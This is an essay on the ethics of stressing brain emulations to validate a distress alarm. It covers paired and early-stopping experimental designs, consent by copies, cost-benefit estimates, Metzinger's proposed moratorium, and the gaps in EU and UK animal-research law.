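| 0 | 65 | 395 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 199 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 42 |

Only one copy in each pair is stressed, so the team would distress nine copies instead of 64. If each stressed copy endured six weeks of stress, validating 50 versions of the emulation would then involve about 52 years of stress in total instead of 370.

Nobody knows whether the correlation between copies would be as high as 0.9. Copies will drift apart over time, especially if the simulation includes random noise, and some may react to stress much more strongly than others. The team could estimate the drift without distressing anyone by running pairs of unstressed copies. Short experiments leave less time for drift, which is another reason to prefer them.

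If all nine pairs come from the scan of one mouse, the experiment can show that the test works for that mouse, but it also gives little evidence about other brains, because the scanned mouse might have been one of the many that resist stress. This doesn't matter if the team plans to run only copies of that mouse. For an alarm that works on mouse emulations in general, the team should take its nine pairs from nine scanned mice, which would distress no more copies.

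### Small steps and automatic stops

A six-week stress schedule normally runs to the end even if the mood test could have detected a change in the first week. The team could instead compare the stressed copies' scores with those of their unstressed partners after three days and then after one, two, four and six weeks, and stop as soon as the scores differed reliably.

Each check adds a chance of a false positive, and with five independent checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Using a 1% level at each check keeps the overall chance at 5% or less, but raises the number of pairs needed from nine to 13. If the difference appeared after a week, about as long as the shift took in Hales and colleagues' restrained rats, the experiment would cause 13 subject-weeks of stress instead of 384. Even if it ran for all six weeks, it would cause 78.

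If the team stops early, it never sees how the alarm responds to a deep low mood. This is a problem mainly if a copy's mood collapses suddenly, because when mood sinks gradually, the alarm should go off while the low mood is still mild.

The team also needs a limit on how severe the stress can be, because it will be tempted to try something harsher if the mood test detects nothing. Sandberg's principle of analogy implies a limit no higher than an ethics committee would allow for a living mouse. The team should set the limit before the experiment starts, so that a disappointing result can't influence it.

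Software can enforce these limits better than staff, particularly when a simulated day passes in 14 minutes. It can't rely only on the alarm to decide when to stop a run, because the team hasn't validated the alarm yet. It could also check whether the copy eats, sleeps and moves normally, and whether its brain activity stays within the range recorded in healthy mice. Sandberg says in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that activity unlike a real animal's would suggest a poor simulation. He thinks the equivalent of an epileptic seizure would probably mean that the copy was not conscious, but he finds that case more worrying. The team should stop the run in both cases, since it could not learn much about mood from such a copy.

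A team that pauses an emulation on a false alarm loses very little, because it can look at the emulation and continue from the same instant, whereas a researcher who lifts a rat out of the water too early loses the trial. The team can therefore set far more cautious limits than an animal laboratory would.

Someone outside the team may still have to check that it keeps to these limits. Chomanski doubts that official monitoring would protect emulations reliably, because the monitors would have interests of their own. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of mistreated animal emulations and keep part of the damages, though he admits that this could give them a financial interest in the mistreatment.

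After the experiment, the team should return the emulation to a good state. Restoring the saved state would end the low mood at once, although it would not undo the distress. The team could also try treatment. Hinchcliffe, Stuart and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid-acting antidepressant drugs modulate affective bias in rats*, used FG 7142 or corticosterone to make rats avoid a digging material, then gave them ketamine, psilocybin or scopolamine. An hour later, the avoidance had largely gone. A day after low doses of ketamine or psilocybin, the rats preferred the material they would otherwise have avoided.

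That experiment changed how the rats valued a memory, and the anxiety itself had presumably worn off before the treatment. It shows that some aftereffects of a short drug challenge can be reversed, but not that a single dose would cure a mouse stressed for six weeks.

### Virtual painkillers

*The Interests of Digital Minds* lists pain relief among the standard refinements in animal research. Sandberg proposes the same for emulations. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could be "way better than real painkillers", because programmers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

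Removing pain would help when it is only a side effect of the procedure. In social defeat, for example, the team could let the simulated attacker win every fight without making its bites hurt. The copy might still learn that it always loses and can't get away. If its mood fell as a result, the team could run the experiment without causing pain.

As Ars Technica points out, though, the proposal assumes that pain is the only source of suffering. To prevent the suffering in a low mood, the team would have to remove the bad feeling, and it is hard to see how it could then validate the alarm. If the feeling is what makes a mouse lose interest in sugar water, a copy without the feeling will keep drinking and the alarm will have nothing to detect. If the copy loses interest anyway, the alarm may go off, but the team will have tested it on a copy that isn't suffering.

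A virtual painkiller might also hide the signs of distress without removing it. A surgical patient who receives a paralyzing drug but no anesthetic lies still and feels everything. A team that adjusted its painkiller until the emulation looked calm could make the same mistake, and it would need a working distress alarm to find out. Virtual painkillers are still worth using against physical pain, but the team can't rely on them to make a low mood harmless.

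### When the copy is a person

A human emulation could say how it felt. The team could check the alarm against these reports, which might allow much milder experiments. The emulation could also refuse to take part.

Suppose a volunteer named Ana agrees before her brain is scanned to let the team put her copy through two weeks of stress. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Cerullo's view that personal identity can branch into several copies, each continuing the original's consciousness. If that is right, the copy is Ana and has already agreed. Sandberg told Live Science that contract law would need updating to settle whether a contract applies to both copies of a person who signed it.

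The consent form Ana signed does not oblige her copy to continue, whether or not the two are the same person. If they are different people, Ana had no right to consent for the copy, and if they are the same person, she can change her mind as any volunteer can. The form is some evidence that the copy will agree, but the team should ask her again when she wakes, before the stress begins, because she will then know that she is the one who has to go through it. If the original Ana survived the scan, she signed the form but would feel none of the stress.

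Copying also makes it easy to get around a refusal. If the copy said no, the team could restore the saved state and ask again in a different way. If each new copy had a 20% chance of agreeing, the team would get at least one yes in five attempts about two-thirds of the time. A refusal by one copy should therefore count for every copy made from that saved state.

The io9 article on Sandberg's talk proposes rights for fully conscious human emulations, including a right not to be shut down "against one's will" and a right not to be experimented on. The second right has no exception for consent, so read literally, it would rule out volunteers too. Live Science notes that some experiments are already considered unacceptable even when researchers perform them on themselves, but Sandberg points out that ideas about acceptable suffering have changed over time.

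If the copy agrees, she must be able to stop the experiment. She can't walk out of the laboratory, because she depends on the people who run the computer. At 100 times real speed, an hour's wait for someone to read her request would last more than four days for her. She needs a control inside the simulation that pauses it immediately.

The team would also have to decide what happens to Ana's copy next. Sandberg, quoted in MercatorNet, argues that if we may not pull the plug on a person, we may not do so to the equivalent emulation, which might leave us with many emulated "patients" to look after. If the team left her in a low mood, it could owe her care for as long as she needed it.

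The hardest problem is that the experiment may weaken a copy's ability to withdraw. Animals that have learned helplessness fail to take an available escape. Gencturk and Unal describe research in which helplessness people learned in one task carried over to others. A copy who had become hopeless might know about the stop control and not bother to use it, so the team couldn't treat her silence as consent.

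The simulation could pause every simulated day unless the emulated person asks to continue. But a depressed person might ask to continue out of guilt, or because she no longer cares what happens to her. So she should also set limits before the stress begins, such as stopping if she sleeps badly for three nights. These limits should only be used to end the experiment sooner, never to continue it after she has asked to stop.

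As another safeguard, the team could let the unstressed copy watch the stressed one and stop the experiment if she chose. She shares all of Ana's memories up to the moment the two runs separated, so she probably knows better than any doctor what the stressed copy would have wanted when she was well. But watching might lower her own mood, so the team would need a third copy as the control.

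## Whether better welfare monitoring could justify inducing distress

Even a carefully designed experiment would make some copies miserable, so the team would need a good reason to run it. The best available reason is to protect later copies, because an unvalidated mood test may fail to detect low mood in many of them. Distressing a dozen copies for a few weeks could prevent years of distress in the others.

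European Union law already accepts this kind of reasoning for animals. Its directive on animal research lists animal welfare and better farm conditions among the aims that can justify an experiment on animals.

### The condition

The argument works only if both of these statements are true:

1. The distress that validation causes is smaller than the later distress that the test newly detects and that someone then relieves.
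2. No less harmful route would give the same gain.

Validating a mood test helps emulations only if it changes what people do. Researchers may act on warnings they would have dismissed, or repair a test that doesn't work. The benefit doesn't include everything the test detects, because validation doesn't make the test more sensitive. If the test was already good, the researchers could have trusted it without validation and received the same warnings. The benefit also excludes low moods they would have noticed anyway when the emulations stopped eating.

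In a hypothetical comparison with assumed numbers, a large project will run 10,000 copies for a simulated year each and validates its alarm with the paired design, which stresses 13 copies for six weeks at most. A small project will run 500 copies and stresses 64 in the conventional way.

| | Large project | Small project |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood that routine checks would miss (3% of the later copies' time) | 300 years | 15 years |
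| Part that staff notice only because of the validation (one-third) | 100 years | 5 years |
| Part that they then relieve (30%) | 30 years | 1.5 years |
| Expected relief, if the validation has a 30% chance of success | 9 years | 0.45 years |
| Distress that the validation causes | 1.5 years | 7.4 years |
| Result | passes | fails |

The small project would fail even if it switched to the paired design, because 1.5 years is still more than 0.45. The large project passes by a factor of six, provided that a year of induced low mood is no worse than a year of low mood that arises naturally. But that margin is small for a calculation based on guesses. Halving any three of the five assumptions behind the 9 years would reduce the figure to about 1.1 years, and the project would fail. It would also fail if the team repeated the validation for 50 versions of the emulation to protect the same 10,000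 copies, since that would cause about 75 years of distress.

These figures also depend on the team having no gentler way to validate its alarm. Suppose old recordings and comparisons with living brains were enough for the staff to notice 80 of the 100 years. Stressing copies would then help them notice only the other 20, and the expected relief would fall from 9 years to 1.8, barely more than the harm. If better simulated housing also halved the amount of low mood, the relief would fall to 0.9 years and the large project would also do more harm than good. So the team should take these harmless steps first and then recalculate.

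### Using some copies for the sake of others

Many people believe that it is wrong to treat someone merely as a means, an idea they usually trace to Immanuel Kant. The experiment would benefit only other copies, not the 13 stressed ones. Bradley and Saad argue that a benefit to one individual doesn't cancel a wrong to another. If a thief steals from you, giving a gift to a stranger doesn't repair the wrong. They allow that causing suffering may not be wrong when it is necessary to prevent something worse, but their example is medical treatment, where the person who suffers is usually the one who benefits.

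Savulescu offers a way to answer the objection in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*. He imagines an epidemic in which everyone falls unconscious and only one person in six recovers. Doctors can save the other five by draining the blood of the one who would have recovered, killing that person. Someone who didn't know which of the six they would be has a five in six chance of waking up if the doctors do this, and a one in six chance otherwise. Savulescu would choose the extraction. He extends the reasoning to animals by asking what research rules we would choose if we might be reborn as either a human or a laboratory animal.

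The copies fit this test unusually well. A mouse can't really become another mouse, but all the copies in an experiment may come from one saved state, at which point it is still undecided which of them will be stressed. In the large project, a copy equally likely to be any of them would face a little over an hour of extra distress on average and be spared about eight hours.

This reply won't persuade someone who fully accepts the objection and so thinks the patient who would have recovered has a right not to be drained, whatever everyone would have agreed to beforehand. Averaging over all the positions a copy might occupy also gives the same answer as adding up the distress, which is the calculation the objection rejects. But anyone who rejects the stress experiment for this reason must also reject nearly all harmful research on living animals, since laboratory mice don't benefit from it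 either. That position is consistent, but current law isn't based on it.

Savulescu's standards would still constrain the experiment, because he thinks researchers should create a sentient being as a research subject only if they can give it a minimally decent life. Whether a copy gets such a life depends on when its life began. If it continues the scanned mouse's life, the six bad weeks are one part of a longer life. If it is a new being and the team deletes it after the experiment, those six weeks are its whole life, and the experiment is wrong by his standard. The team could avoid the problem by treating the copy's low mood afterward and letting it live on in good conditions for much longer than six weeks, which would take some computing time.

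### Benefits that may never arrive

Researchers put animals through the forced swim test for decades before regulators rejected it as a model of depression. Savulescu warns of a "great fudge" in weighing such experiments, in which people overestimate the benefit to humans or underestimate the harm to animals. A team that has spent years developing a distress alarm for emulations would be tempted to overestimate the alarm's benefits and underestimate the harm of testing it.

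In the large project, validation would cause 1.5 years of distress and relieve 30 years if it succeeded, so it would break even with only a 5% chance of success. But it would relieve nothing if the team ignored the result. Before stressing any copies, the team could therefore write down which scores would make it abandon the alarm, and what the staff will do when the alarm goes off, including which experiments they will stop. If the team can't name an experiment it would stop, the expected relief is close to zero.

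European law also requires an authority to assess every project with severe procedures afterwards, including whether it achieved its objectives and how much harm it did. The same assessment of an emulation study would show whether anyone had used the alarm to help a copy. The next committee could then use a real success rate instead of a guess.

Successful validation could also cause harm, because the team may feel free to run more copies and its funders may insist on a validated alarm before they pay for a larger project. In the large project, 270 of the 300 years of missed low mood would remain even with a working alarm. If the result led the team to run 11% more copies, the additional low mood would cancel the gain. Someone who thinks the additional copies would have good lives overall may not regard this as a loss. Anyone else should want a limit on the number of copies that doesn't rise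 when the alarm is validated.

The knowledge could also be misused. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, credits the writer Magnus Vinding with the point that understanding the physical signs of suffering could help malicious people create it more effectively. A sadist could use a reliable misery alarm to learn which changes to a copy made it more miserable. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, would share sensitive technical details only with vetted experts and authorities. That restriction seems right for saved copies in a low mood, but it is harder to justify for the alarm, because other laboratories would need it to protect their own copies.

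### Declining to build

The team could prevent all 300 years of missed low mood by not running the 10,000 copies. Metzinger goes further and proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that science has no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to all kinds of hardware. Nobody can therefore calculate the risk of what he calls a "suffering explosion", in which conscious machines might one day outnumber people, and he thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. The ban could end early or continue past 2050, depending on the evidence, and he wants serious research on artificial suffering in the meantime.

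The emulation team couldn't easily claim an exemption from Metzinger's proposed moratorium. It wants a test for distress because it thinks its emulations might suffer, so it would be taking that risk knowingly. Metzinger acknowledges that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first produces it, a problem he calls a "diabolic dialectic". Inducing distress in a detailed mouse emulation to validate a mood test would be a clear example.

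Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calls Metzinger's argument a category mistake, like saying "The number two is blue", on the grounds that it assigns a property of real animals to imaginary machines and then demands action as if the machines were real. This is not a strong criticism, since engineers also set safety rules for bridges that nobody has built yet. Metzinger also doesn't assume that every conscious machine would suffer. He lists four conditions that suffering requires, including a conscious model of oneself and states that feel bad, and he allows that there may still be no conscious machines centuries from now. The criticism is even weaker for emulations, because their builders are trying to reproduce an animal that does suffer.

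Other critics accept the danger but oppose a ban. Butlin and Lappas note that developers may create conscious systems by accident while pursuing better performance. Their example is Perceiver, a neural network whose designers implemented some elements of a global workspace without intending to, and they think responsible researchers should learn to recognize such cases. This argument is weaker for emulations, because mapping 70 million neurons takes deliberate effort. Chomanski adds that outlawing emulations would give up their benefits and might leave the work to unscrupulous people on a black market.

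Several authors would allow some risk under strict limits. Butlin and Lappas would let organizations develop possibly conscious systems only if the work contributes significantly to preventing mistreatment or understanding the benefits and risks of machine consciousness, and only with effective safeguards against suffering. They want developers to increase capabilities gradually, assess each system before building the next, and consult outside experts about whether to continue.

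In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) discuss DishBrain, a culture of about a million living neurons on a chip that learned to play the video game Pong. They would rather researchers avoided making anything capable of morally relevant experience, but they think a moratorium on all related research may go too far. Until there is some consensus on how to measure consciousness, they would limit such experiments' uses, duration, and number and types of neurons. They add that society might come to accept some artificial suffering, as it accepts some animal suffering in research. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) recommends against intentionally building conscious AI but supports research on tests for consciousness.

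Metzinger's argument is much stronger against the 10,000 later copies than against the validation experiment. The experiment is limited to 78 subject-weeks, though nobody knows how intense the distress would be. Nobody can calculate how many copies people will make afterward or what they will do to them. Butlin and Lappas come close to agreeing. Their rule of thumb is that protecting future systems can justify some experiments, but large-scale use of systems that are likely to be conscious is very unlikely to be justified.

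The large project passes only because it plans to run so many copies, but a team can't justify distressing 13 copies by pointing to a danger that it is about to create and could avoid. Not running the later copies would be less harmful, so the project fails the requirement to use the least harmful route unless those copies are worth running for some other reason, such as finding treatments for human patients.

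If other laboratories will run copies anyway, as the team might argue, the validation could still be worthwhile. But the same argument would excuse almost anything. In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, the company that mistreats her could defend itself by saying that its rivals would otherwise capture the market. Bradley and Saad want to delay such systems until the ethical problems are resolved, although they suspect that not creating them may be unrealistic. A team that relies on what others will do should at least be able to name the laboratories and show that they would use its alarm and that the alarm works on their versions of the emulation.

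### What the law covers

A European directive requires researchers to get permission before stressing living mice for six weeks. It covers any use of a protected animal that may hurt it at least as much as a skilled injection with a needle. An authority must weigh the expected harm against the expected benefit, assign a severity class and check that no method without live animals would work. The directive forbids severe distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, with a narrow exception. Inspectors must visit at least a third of the laboratories each year, sometimes without warning.

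None of this applies to a mouse emulation, because the directive protects only live animals. Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* has nearly the same scope. It treats an animal as living until its circulation permanently stops or its brain is destroyed. Mapping every synapse currently means cutting the brain into thin slices, so the mouse would lose its legal protection before its emulation first ran.

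European law restricts the reuse of animals, and an animal that has been through a severe procedure normally cannot be put through another. A laboratory could load a saved copy of a miserable emulation a thousand times without breaking that rule. The University of Nottingham's *Animal Research at Nottingham* describes a system of three licenses, enforced by the Home Office, for British work that may distress protected animals. The emulation team would need these licenses only for any living mice that it scanned or recorded.

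Policy even favors moving these tests from animals to software. The UK Government's 2025 strategy defines alternative methods as ones that "do not use protected animals" or that use fewer of them, and a stressed emulation meets that definition. The European directive requires researchers to use a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible. As mouse emulations became more faithful, the legal pressure to stress them instead of mice would grow, and so would the reasons to think they could suffer. These rules could therefore shift harm from mice to emulations, which have no legal protection.

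Legislators have extended legal protection to new kinds of research animals before. *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* covers cephalopods because scientific evidence showed that they can feel pain and distress, and Britain added them to its own law through *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012*. Emulations would be harder to add. A British minister can extend the Act to other invertebrates by order, but software isn't an animal, so Parliament would probably have to change the Act itself. There is also no comparable evidence that emulations can feel pain or distress, and a successful mood test wouldn't provide it, since an emulation could have a low mood without feeling it.

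### Ethics committees or competing protectors

One remedy is to have the committees that review animal experiments review emulation experiments too. Following Sandberg's principle of treating a copy like the animal it copies, they would apply the same limits to an emulation as to the original animal. John Basl, a philosopher whom Chomanski quotes, warns that without oversight, researchers are less likely to consider their subjects' welfare.

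Chomanski doubts that committees would help much, because he finds little solid evidence that review boards protect the subjects of current research. American animal welfare law excludes most laboratory rats and mice, and some scholars think the authorities enforce it poorly. He would rather rely on competition. A human emulation that could earn money would pay an agency to protect it and switch to another if the first did a bad job, so agencies would profit from protecting emulations well. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, and countries would then compete for their taxes.

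This scheme might suit an emulation with a paid job, but it would do little for the subject of a stress experiment. A copy run for six weeks to induce distress has no income. It also can't leave unless whoever controls the computer is required to release its file, and enforcing that would take the kind of central authority that Chomanski distrusts. He accepts that his scheme probably won't work for animal emulations, which can't sign contracts, and proposes letting outsiders sue on their behalf instead. Companies that insure laboratories against such suits might then have a reason to prevent mistreatment.

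Lawsuits come after the harm, though. A fast run could finish overnight, and the team could delete the copies before anyone outside knew they had existed. Because stress experiments are planned in advance, a committee can refuse permission beforehand. Prior review has a mixed record, since British regulators licensed the forced swim test for years before an independent committee's advice led them to restrict it. Chomanski's evidence against review boards is mostly that nobody knows how well they work, and we know even less about protection agencies that have never existed. For mouse emulations, prior review seems clearly better, with lawsuits as a backup against teams that exceed their permission.

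Committees would have to change how they approve experiments. European authorities have 40 working days to decide on an application, and a team that updated its emulation every week would produce eight new versions in that time. Instead of reviewing each version, a committee could approve a yearly allowance of subject-time under stress, perhaps the 78 subject-weeks of one paired experiment. The team would then have to save its allowance for versions with changes likely to affect mood.
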